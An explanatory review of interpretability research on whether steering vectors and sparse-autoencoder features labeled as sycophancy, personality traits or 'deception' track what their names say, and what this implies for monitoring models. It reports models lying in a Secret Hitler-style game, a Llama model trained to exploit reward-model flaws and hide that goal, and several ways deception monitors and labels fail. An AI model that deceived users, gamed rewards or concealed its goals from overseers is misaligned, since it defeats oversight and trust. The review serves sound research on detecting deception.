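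The role names did not reliably predict the vectors' effects. The Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator vectors did not reliably make the models more sycophantic, though Qwen already agreed with users so often that an increase would have been hard to see. Steering toward Scientist or Contrarian reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but Qwen became less sycophantic when steered away from them. Someone who chose a vector and its sign by name alone could easily have made a model more sycophantic when trying to make it less so.

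Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason to expect many vectors with the same effect. For a small push, the change in the model's output scores is approximately

αJv,

where J is a matrix that describes how the outputs respond to each number in the activations. If v₀ is a direction to which the outputs don't respond, then Jv₀ = 0 and

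J(v + v₀) = Jv.

The vectors v and v + v₀ therefore steer the model in the same way. As with the rotated reward dimensions, we can't tell from behavior alone which is right.

This argument matters most for monitoring. Suppose the output depends only on the first of two activations. Steering with (1, 0) and with (1, 2) then has the same effect, because both add 1 to the first activation. But when the activations are (0, 3), their dot products with the two vectors are 0 and 6, so a monitor using the second vector would raise an alarm while one using the first wouldn't. A successful steering test therefore doesn't show that a vector works for detection, which researchers need to test separately.

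It is less clear how many such directions a real model has, because J changes from prompt to prompt and v₀ must have no effect on any of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect the number to be large but didn't measure it. Instead, they added random perpendicular directions to vectors for formality, politeness and humor in two models, and found almost no change in trait scores.

Unfortunately, the random directions on their own scored 96% to 101% as high as the real vectors. The steering was probably too weak, or the scoring too crude, to show a difference, since the scores came mainly from lists of marker words and it seems unlikely that almost any direction makes a model polite. Kelkar and colleagues' role vectors are better evidence that different vectors can produce similar behavior, at least in Gemma, where random vectors had little effect.

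Venkatesh and Kurapath also list assumptions that would make a vector unique, for example that the trait keeps the same direction across contexts while accidental differences change. Researchers can check this by building a vector for the same trait in several ways.

### The same name in different contexts

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) built vectors for the same traits at 17 points in the training of OLMo 3 7B. A half-trained model can't follow chat instructions, so they described a character called Alex, who was evil, sycophantic, impolite or humorous, and had the model continue the description.

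They could build a working vector after 0.22% of pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, but some could still steer the finished chat model, so quite different directions again had similar effects. The difference in direction could be partly due to noise in the early answers, or to real changes in what the model had learned about the trait.

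To see whether the meaning of "evil" had changed, the researchers sorted the model's evil answers into four kinds from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, harm in response to a threatened ego, harm for an ideal, and sadism. Sadism became more common early in training. Among sycophantic answers, fewer avoided addressing a user's problematic view. The increase in sadism also appeared in a second model, Apertus 8B, but the change in sycophancy did not.

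These categories show that the same method and the same word can yield a different mixture of examples. They describe the answers used to build the vectors, though, so they don't directly show that a later vector makes a model more sadistic. The format of the prompts also affected which kinds of evil appeared. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used a description, a dialogue, and a story about Alex, and the vectors increased evil answers in all three formats. A vector labeled "evil" may therefore be useful in many settings even though its content depends on how the examples were requested.

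Whether a vector matches its label can also depend on the role the finished model is playing. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* rebuilt trait vectors while prompts made the model adopt various personas. The direction for a trait such as assertiveness changed with the persona, and the changes corresponded to differences in how well the vectors steered the model and detected the trait. Most persona vectors come from the default assistant, so their labels have the least support when a model has drifted into another character, which is when someone using a vector as a monitor would rely on it most.

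### Personality traits that move together

Big Five vectors are well suited to testing specificity because researchers can steer one trait and score all five. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) did this with Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B. For each trait, they steered the model up and down with equal strength, had GPT-4o-mini rate the answers from 1 to 5, and subtracted the ratings for downward steering from those for upward steering. They then repeated the test after making the five vectors orthogonal (perpendicular to one another). The table shows the results for Llama.

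| Steered trait | Change in that trait | Largest change in another trait | Change in that trait (orthogonal) | Largest change in another trait (orthogonal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
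| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

With the original vectors, the largest side effect was about as big as the intended effect. Making the vectors orthogonal left most of this side effect in place and made the text less fluent. In Ministral, the orthogonal neuroticism vector changed neuroticism by only 0.1 but still lowered extraversion by 1.1.

This may seem odd, because two perpendicular vectors have nothing in common. But what matters is how later layers respond. For a small push, the effect of a vector v_A on trait B is roughly

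g_B · v_A,

where g_B is the direction that raises B's score fastest. Nothing guarantees that g_B points the same way as B's persona vector. If v_A = (1, 0), v_B = (0, 1) and g_B = (1, 1), the vectors are perpendicular, yet either one raises B's score by 1.

The judge may have exaggerated the side effects. Four of the Big Five traits sound desirable and neuroticism doesn't, so the halo effect could raise four ratings and lower the fifth. But the halo effect can't be the whole explanation, because in a milder version of the adjustment, the conscientiousness vector raised agreeableness by 2.4 points and lowered extraversion by 1.2. Human ratings, or a separate judge for each trait, would give a clearer answer.

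Studies disagree about how much the original vectors overlap. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports clear correlations between Big Five vectors, and that making them strictly orthogonal made steering much weaker. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* found nearly perpendicular vectors for the Big Five and for the Myers–Briggs types, but more overlap in a set of traits not organized by any psychological theory. *PERSONA* (2026) also treats Big Five vectors as roughly orthogonal and combines them by arithmetic. This method averaged 9.60 on one personality benchmark, compared with 9.61 for fine-tuning.

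A model can score well on the requested traits while its other traits change in unwanted ways. The study that found nearly perpendicular vectors also found, as Bhandari and colleagues did, that removing the remaining overlap had a negligible effect on behavior. Perpendicular vectors aren't necessarily independent, though a small angle between two vectors can be a sign that they're interchangeable, as with Kant and utilitarianism.

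### What an inexact label is good for

A developer who wants a less sycophantic model can measure sycophancy and the main side effects directly, then keep whichever vector does best, even if it doesn't represent exactly sycophancy. The Skeptic and Judge vectors passed one such check. With either of them, Qwen still gave the correct answer to all 16 factual claims that Kelkar and colleagues tried, half of them true and half false. That is a very small test, and nobody checked whether the model lost other abilities.

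The developer would have to measure the vectors again for each new task. Subbiah and colleagues tuned their style vectors on short questions and then used them for summaries and emails, where many of the traits became much weaker and a few, including the style of a tweet, became stronger. The two tests used different judges, which may explain some of the difference, but scores on the original questions evidently did not predict scores on the new tasks well. Prompting may be the better choice where it can produce the same trait. It separated the ethical frameworks far more clearly than any vector did, and in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) explicit descriptions of a personality consistently overrode steering.

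The same study found Big Five directions more dependable for detecting personality than for changing it. But an accurate label matters more for detection, because the person reading the result wants to know which trait is present. A projection onto the Kantian vector would probably be high for utilitarian arguments too, since the two vectors are so similar. The projection might work well for detecting answers that apply some ethical theory, but tests on labeled answers would have to confirm this. A monitor for "evil" would need similar tests on answers that are only rude, sarcastic or fictional, with the model in several roles.

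The label matters most when somebody uses a vector to describe what a model is like. A high projection onto the utilitarian vector is poor evidence that a model has utilitarian values, even if steering with that vector reliably changes the model's moral advice. Publishing the two sets of instructions along with the vector would help. "Kantian reasons versus any reasons" is a clumsier label than "Kantian", but it makes clear what the vector was built from and which rival interpretations to test.

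## What happened when researchers relied on features labeled “deception”?

A feature labeled "deception" might be active on text about deception, such as a news report on fraud, or on a character who deceives, such as the con man in a novel. It might also be active when the model itself is deceiving somebody. An auditor can treat the feature's activity as a warning only if it tracks the model's own deception rather than deception as a topic.

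A labeler can hardly tell whether a feature tracks the model's own lying or text about lying, because it sees only short excerpts, mostly of text the model didn't write. For example, "I am a Liberal" is a lie if the prompt gave the speaker a different secret role thousands of tokens earlier, but a 32-token snippet would leave that out. A feature for the model's own lying might therefore get a label such as "statements of group membership", while features for text about lying get the label "deception" because their snippets contain words like "betrayed". A database search for "deception" would then return mostly features for text about lying, even if every label is a fair description of its snippets.

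The forum post *Symbol Concept Dissociation in SAE Steering* describes a similar result. Steering with features that activated on a control value in the prompt did not reliably change the behavior that the value specified. Steering with a direction built by contrasting activations did, and the largest components of that direction were almost all different features from the first set.

### A game that rewards lying

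*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma et al., 2025) tested deception labels on lies that models told in a game based on the board game Secret Hitler. Each model read a transcript of five finished rounds in which it was secretly the Fascist leader, who wins by getting elected president. The other players then asked which side it was on. A rule forbade lying, but nobody enforced it. All 38 models lied at least once.

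The researchers used GemmaScope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma models. Features labeled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one feature, about secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. Some of these labels may still be true, since a player who claims to be a Liberal isn't writing about misinformation in the news. The rules of the game do mention deception, so a feature that tracks the topic of deception should be active on the rules and inactive during the lie. Measuring the feature's activity on the two passages separately would test this.

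The researchers then adjusted more than 100 features in Llama 3.3 70B, using Goodfire's tools and a version of the game with Snails and Slugs in place of political parties. The model played the Slugs' leader, and it kept claiming to be a Snail when they turned deception features down as far as possible. It lied at both the lowest and the highest setting of the feature "tactical deception and misdirection methods". Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning them.

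The comparison with bananas isn't quite fair, because lying is an act, not a topic. "I am a Snail" doesn't mention deception, so a feature for the topic of deception could work perfectly without affecting that lie. A closer comparison would be to ask the model for an essay on deception and see whether turning the features down stops it from discussing the subject.

DeLeeuw and colleagues also list three exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented lying, but the model became barely coherent. Raising a feature labeled "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that sounded like public apologies. Raising one labeled "people falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly. The last case is a single observation, but it suggests that at least one feature with a deception label was related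 to lying.

The researchers call their findings preliminary. They had no computing budget and lost some of their records. They ran between 2 and 30 games per model and tested the features by hand. Their prompt told the model to play ruthlessly to win, so the lies weren't spontaneous.

The labels may also have been right, and the model may have computed its lie elsewhere. Goodfire's public SAE for Llama 3.3 70B covers only layer 50 of 80, and the decision to lie could come from another layer or from activity that the SAE doesn't capture. Or the model may have just been making a move in a game, in which case a feature for deceiving the user would correctly stay inactive. DeLeeuw and colleagues add that features for lying might be so entangled with playing the game that suppressing them destroys the model's ability to do either.

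The researchers contrast this failure with a success on insider trading. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts about a stockbroker with a tempting tip and sorted its responses by whether it made the trade, found it but held back, or refused. Plots of SAE activity, made without any labels, separated the trades from the refusals. But making a trade isn't lying, and trades differ from refusals in many ways besides honesty. In the smaller of two models, the features that best separated the groups had labels such as "quantity fields in structured data" and "financial trading transactions". These features probably responded to the contents of a trade order, so the result doesn't show that unlabeled features detect deception any better than labeled ones.

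### Suppressing “deception” and asking about consciousness

A much more widely reported experiment used the same Llama model. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, told the model to focus on its own focusing and then asked whether it was subjectively conscious. In each trial, they adjusted two to four features labeled as deception or roleplay, such as "acts of deception and dishonesty" and "the assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". The model claimed to be conscious in 96% of the 50 trials where they suppressed the features and in 16% of the 50 where they amplified them.

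If the model's claims of having experiences were an act, amplifying deception and roleplay should produce more of them. Berg and colleagues therefore suggest that, taken at face value, the result implies that models may be roleplaying when they deny having experiences. They don't claim that the model is conscious. Their argument depends on the labels accurately describing the model's own behavior. If the labels don't, the same numbers support quite different conclusions.

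| What the features represent | What the extra claims would mean |
|---|---|
| The model's own deceiving | The denials were insincere |
| Deception and fakery as topics | The model no longer describes its awareness as fake |
| Denials learned in training | The model stops giving a trained answer, which may be true or false |

Some of the published answers fit the second row well. When the features were amplified, the model called itself a machine "designed to maintain the illusion of awareness" and described its words as "a fabrication of awareness". Adding the idea of fakery while a model is talking about its own awareness could easily produce such sentences. Another answer said that the model denied awareness because of its training. Amplifying the idea of deception might make a model accuse itself of deception whether or not the accusation was true, so this answer may not be a real confession.

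Press coverage left out this ambiguity. Futurism's *I'm Sorry, Dave* reported that the team had suppressed a model's "ability to lie or roleplay". The Secret Agenda experiments give a direct reason to doubt this. One of the six features that Berg and colleagues show individually is labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". Both teams used Goodfire's features for the same model, so this is almost certainly the feature that failed to stop the Slug leader from lying.

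### The authors' own checks

Berg and colleagues tested their interpretation by running the same steering on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model answered 44% of the questions truthfully with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified. This supports some connection between the features and truth, but a model that repeats a misconception may be mistaken rather than deceptive. The comparison also lacks a score for the unsteered model, so amplification may have made the answers worse without suppression making them any more honest.

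Next, the researchers replaced the prompt about focusing with three others: writing a history of Rome, generating ideas about consciousness, and no preparation. The model never reported an experience, whichever way they steered it. They take this as evidence that suppression doesn't merely switch off trained denials. But the result also counts against the idea that denials are lies, because suppressing deception should then have brought out the truth after any prompt. One could reply that the model has experiences only while it attends to itself, but that would make its ordinary denials true.

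The researchers also tested whether the features represent obedience to safety training in general, using requests for violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm content. With the features suppressed, average ratings for harmful content stayed between 1.00 and 1.35 on a five-point scale, so suppression apparently didn't remove the model's restraints in general. Amplification raised the toxicity rating from 1.00 to 2.05, which would be surprising if the features affected only honesty. These results don't rule out a narrower feature for the standard disclaimers that chat models give about themselves.

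The paper reports no comparison with random features at the same strength. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) compares its own deception features with random feature groups of the same size.

### Replies to the consciousness result

Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, used classifiers rather than steering. They trained the classifiers to read from a model's activations whether the true answer to a question was yes or no. The training questions had known answers, and some prompts ordered the model to say "yes" or "no" regardless, so that the classifiers would have to separate the answer the model represented as true from the one it was about to write. They then asked about 50 questions on consciousness. When the questions were about Llama 3.1 70B itself, the model gave "yes" an average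 probability of 0.23, and the most reliable classifier gave 0.21. When the questions were about humans, both figures were above 0.95.

They found no clear sign that the denials were untruthful, and suggest that the "deception" features may track compliance with post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. If so, suppressing the features would change what the model believes about itself without revealing a hidden belief. But they did not use the self-referential prompt, and accept that it might create a state their questions missed. "Truth" is also a label on a learned direction, and the scores from two of their three classifiers partly tracked the instruction to say "yes". On Qwen3-32B, one classifier's score on the model's own consciousness rose from about 0.15 to 0.77.

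Other work gives some support to the idea that the denials are trained. *As a Language Model* (2026) found that activation steering alone can reproduce the disclaimer voice, so a model can adopt or drop that voice without becoming more or less honest. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) lists removing a model's refusal direction as one way to get more introspective reports, though those reports were about concepts that researchers had inserted into the activations.

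*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) discusses a possibility that Berg and colleagues had raised themselves. A model might copy the way people write about their inner lives without representing this as a performance, in which case its deception features would not activate. This explains how a model could make a false claim without any sign of deception, but not why amplifying the features makes the claims disappear.

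A follow-up to the prompting experiment, *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions* (2026), found that answers about experience varied more between repeated samples than answers to other questions did. That makes any single answer weaker evidence, but it doesn't show what the features represent. New features with equally uncertain labels wouldn't show this either. According to the survey *The State of AI Consciousness Research*, forthcoming work by Berg, Keeling and Street finds that amplifying "sincerity" features leads two copies of Llama into a rapturous conversation about their own consciousness, but amplifying a feature for earnest-sounding prose might have the same effect.

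### Choosing features by behavior

Researchers can also choose features by comparing two sets of text instead of searching labels, as in the work on "reasoning" features. Berg and Lulla (2026) tried both methods on Llama 3.3 70B in *Exploitation Without Deception*. Searching the labels for antisocial traits turned up features such as "Machiavellian concepts". Comparing answers written by a dark persona with answers written by a kind one turned up three features, none of which the label search had found.

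Both sets of features raised the model's scores on a personality questionnaire. Only the features chosen by comparison also changed its choices in 12 everyday scenarios, raising the average from 1.38 to 2.15 on a five-point scale. Berg and Lulla conclude that features chosen by label change only what a model reports about itself. That would be a serious problem for the consciousness experiment, whose main result is a change of that kind.

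The paper's data don't fully support its conclusion. On moral dilemmas, steering with the features found by label raised the share of harmful choices from 20% to 46% in one set and 56% in another, about as much as steering with the other features did. Steering the other features in the opposite direction also raised it, to 40% and 36%. Steering may have disturbed the model's moral judgment regardless of what the features meant.

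The researchers also report that deception was unaffected, but one of their two tests couldn't have shown much. In that test, a game about misleading a partner, the model's answers stayed the same even when a prompt told it to be Machiavellian. The same prompt pushed scores on the other test, a set of 12 scenarios, almost to the top of the scale.

Features chosen because they are more active during a behavior may respond to wording instead of the behavior itself. An independent researcher studied a version of Llama 3.3 70B that its makers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models and to hide that goal. The researcher fed it 3,573 pairs of responses. In each pair, one response concealed the goal and the other confessed it. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researcher found that 43 of 65,536 features were more active on the concealing responses. One of these responded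 to phrases like "As an AI language model, I'm designed to", and another responded to openings that praise the question.

The original Llama, without the special training, showed about half as large a difference on the praise feature when it read the same responses, so some of that feature's activity comes from the text alone. Another of the 43 features showed almost no difference in the original model, which makes it a better candidate to be tied to the hidden goal. Nobody steered the model with these features, so their effects are unknown.

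*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) did steer the model, using directions taken from deception it was told to commit and from deception it committed unprompted. Each direction came from either the end of the prompt or the response. The table gives a judge's average deception score for fabrications after the researchers suppressed each direction. Without steering, the score was 6.2.

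| Direction | Weak suppression (−0.5) | Medium (−1) | Strong (−1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed, from prompts | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Instructed, from responses | 1.1 | 2.0 | 10.9 |
| Spontaneous, from prompts | 1.4 | 3.6 | 9.1 |
| Spontaneous, from responses | 2.3 | 20.4 | 35.8 |
| Six random directions | 4.5 to 7.0 | 4.1 to 10.5 | 3.1 to 11.8 |

Weakly suppressing each of the four directions reduced fabrication more than suppressing any random direction did. This is better evidence for a "deception" label than either Llama experiment provides. But suppressing the last direction twice as strongly more than tripled the fabrication score, and the judge still rated the text as almost perfectly coherent.

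### Deciding which responses are lies

Researchers who choose features by behavior have to decide which responses are deceptive, and those labels can be wrong too. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship program and the training program MATS, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples. They asked a model a question neutrally, asked again under pressure, and treated a contradiction as a possible lie. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates with full information about each case, and about 25% of the labels changed.

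Some of the contradictions arose by chance. A hint about the user's opinion can make a model change its answer in either direction, and the first labels counted every change toward the user as sycophancy. Among the labels for cases where a model favored its own earlier statements, 46% were unstable when GPT-5 reviewed them. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on all ten sycophancy examples, but on only seven of ten examples of unfaithful reasoning and six of ten examples from games.

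Errors like these limit any test of a deception feature. If a quarter of the labels on the responses are wrong, a feature that detects lies perfectly will appear only 75% accurate, and a feature that follows whatever misled the labelers may score higher. Hopkins and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained models to detect lies. The probability that a detector ranked a lie above a truthful response rose from 0.60 to 0.95 for the kinds of lies in its training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 for other kinds, probably because the detectors had learned what each setting looked like.

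Roleplay is the hardest case because a model playing a company spokesperson who blames a recall on packaging may represent this as speaking for a character, or may even hold different beliefs while in the role. The same doubt applies to the Slug leader. A cleaner test would keep the sentence "I am a Snail" and change only the secret role, so that the sentence is a lie in one game and true in the other. A feature for lying should activate differently in the two games. To test whether the feature also activates for lies outside a game, researchers would need a second pair of examples in which the model misleads its actual user.
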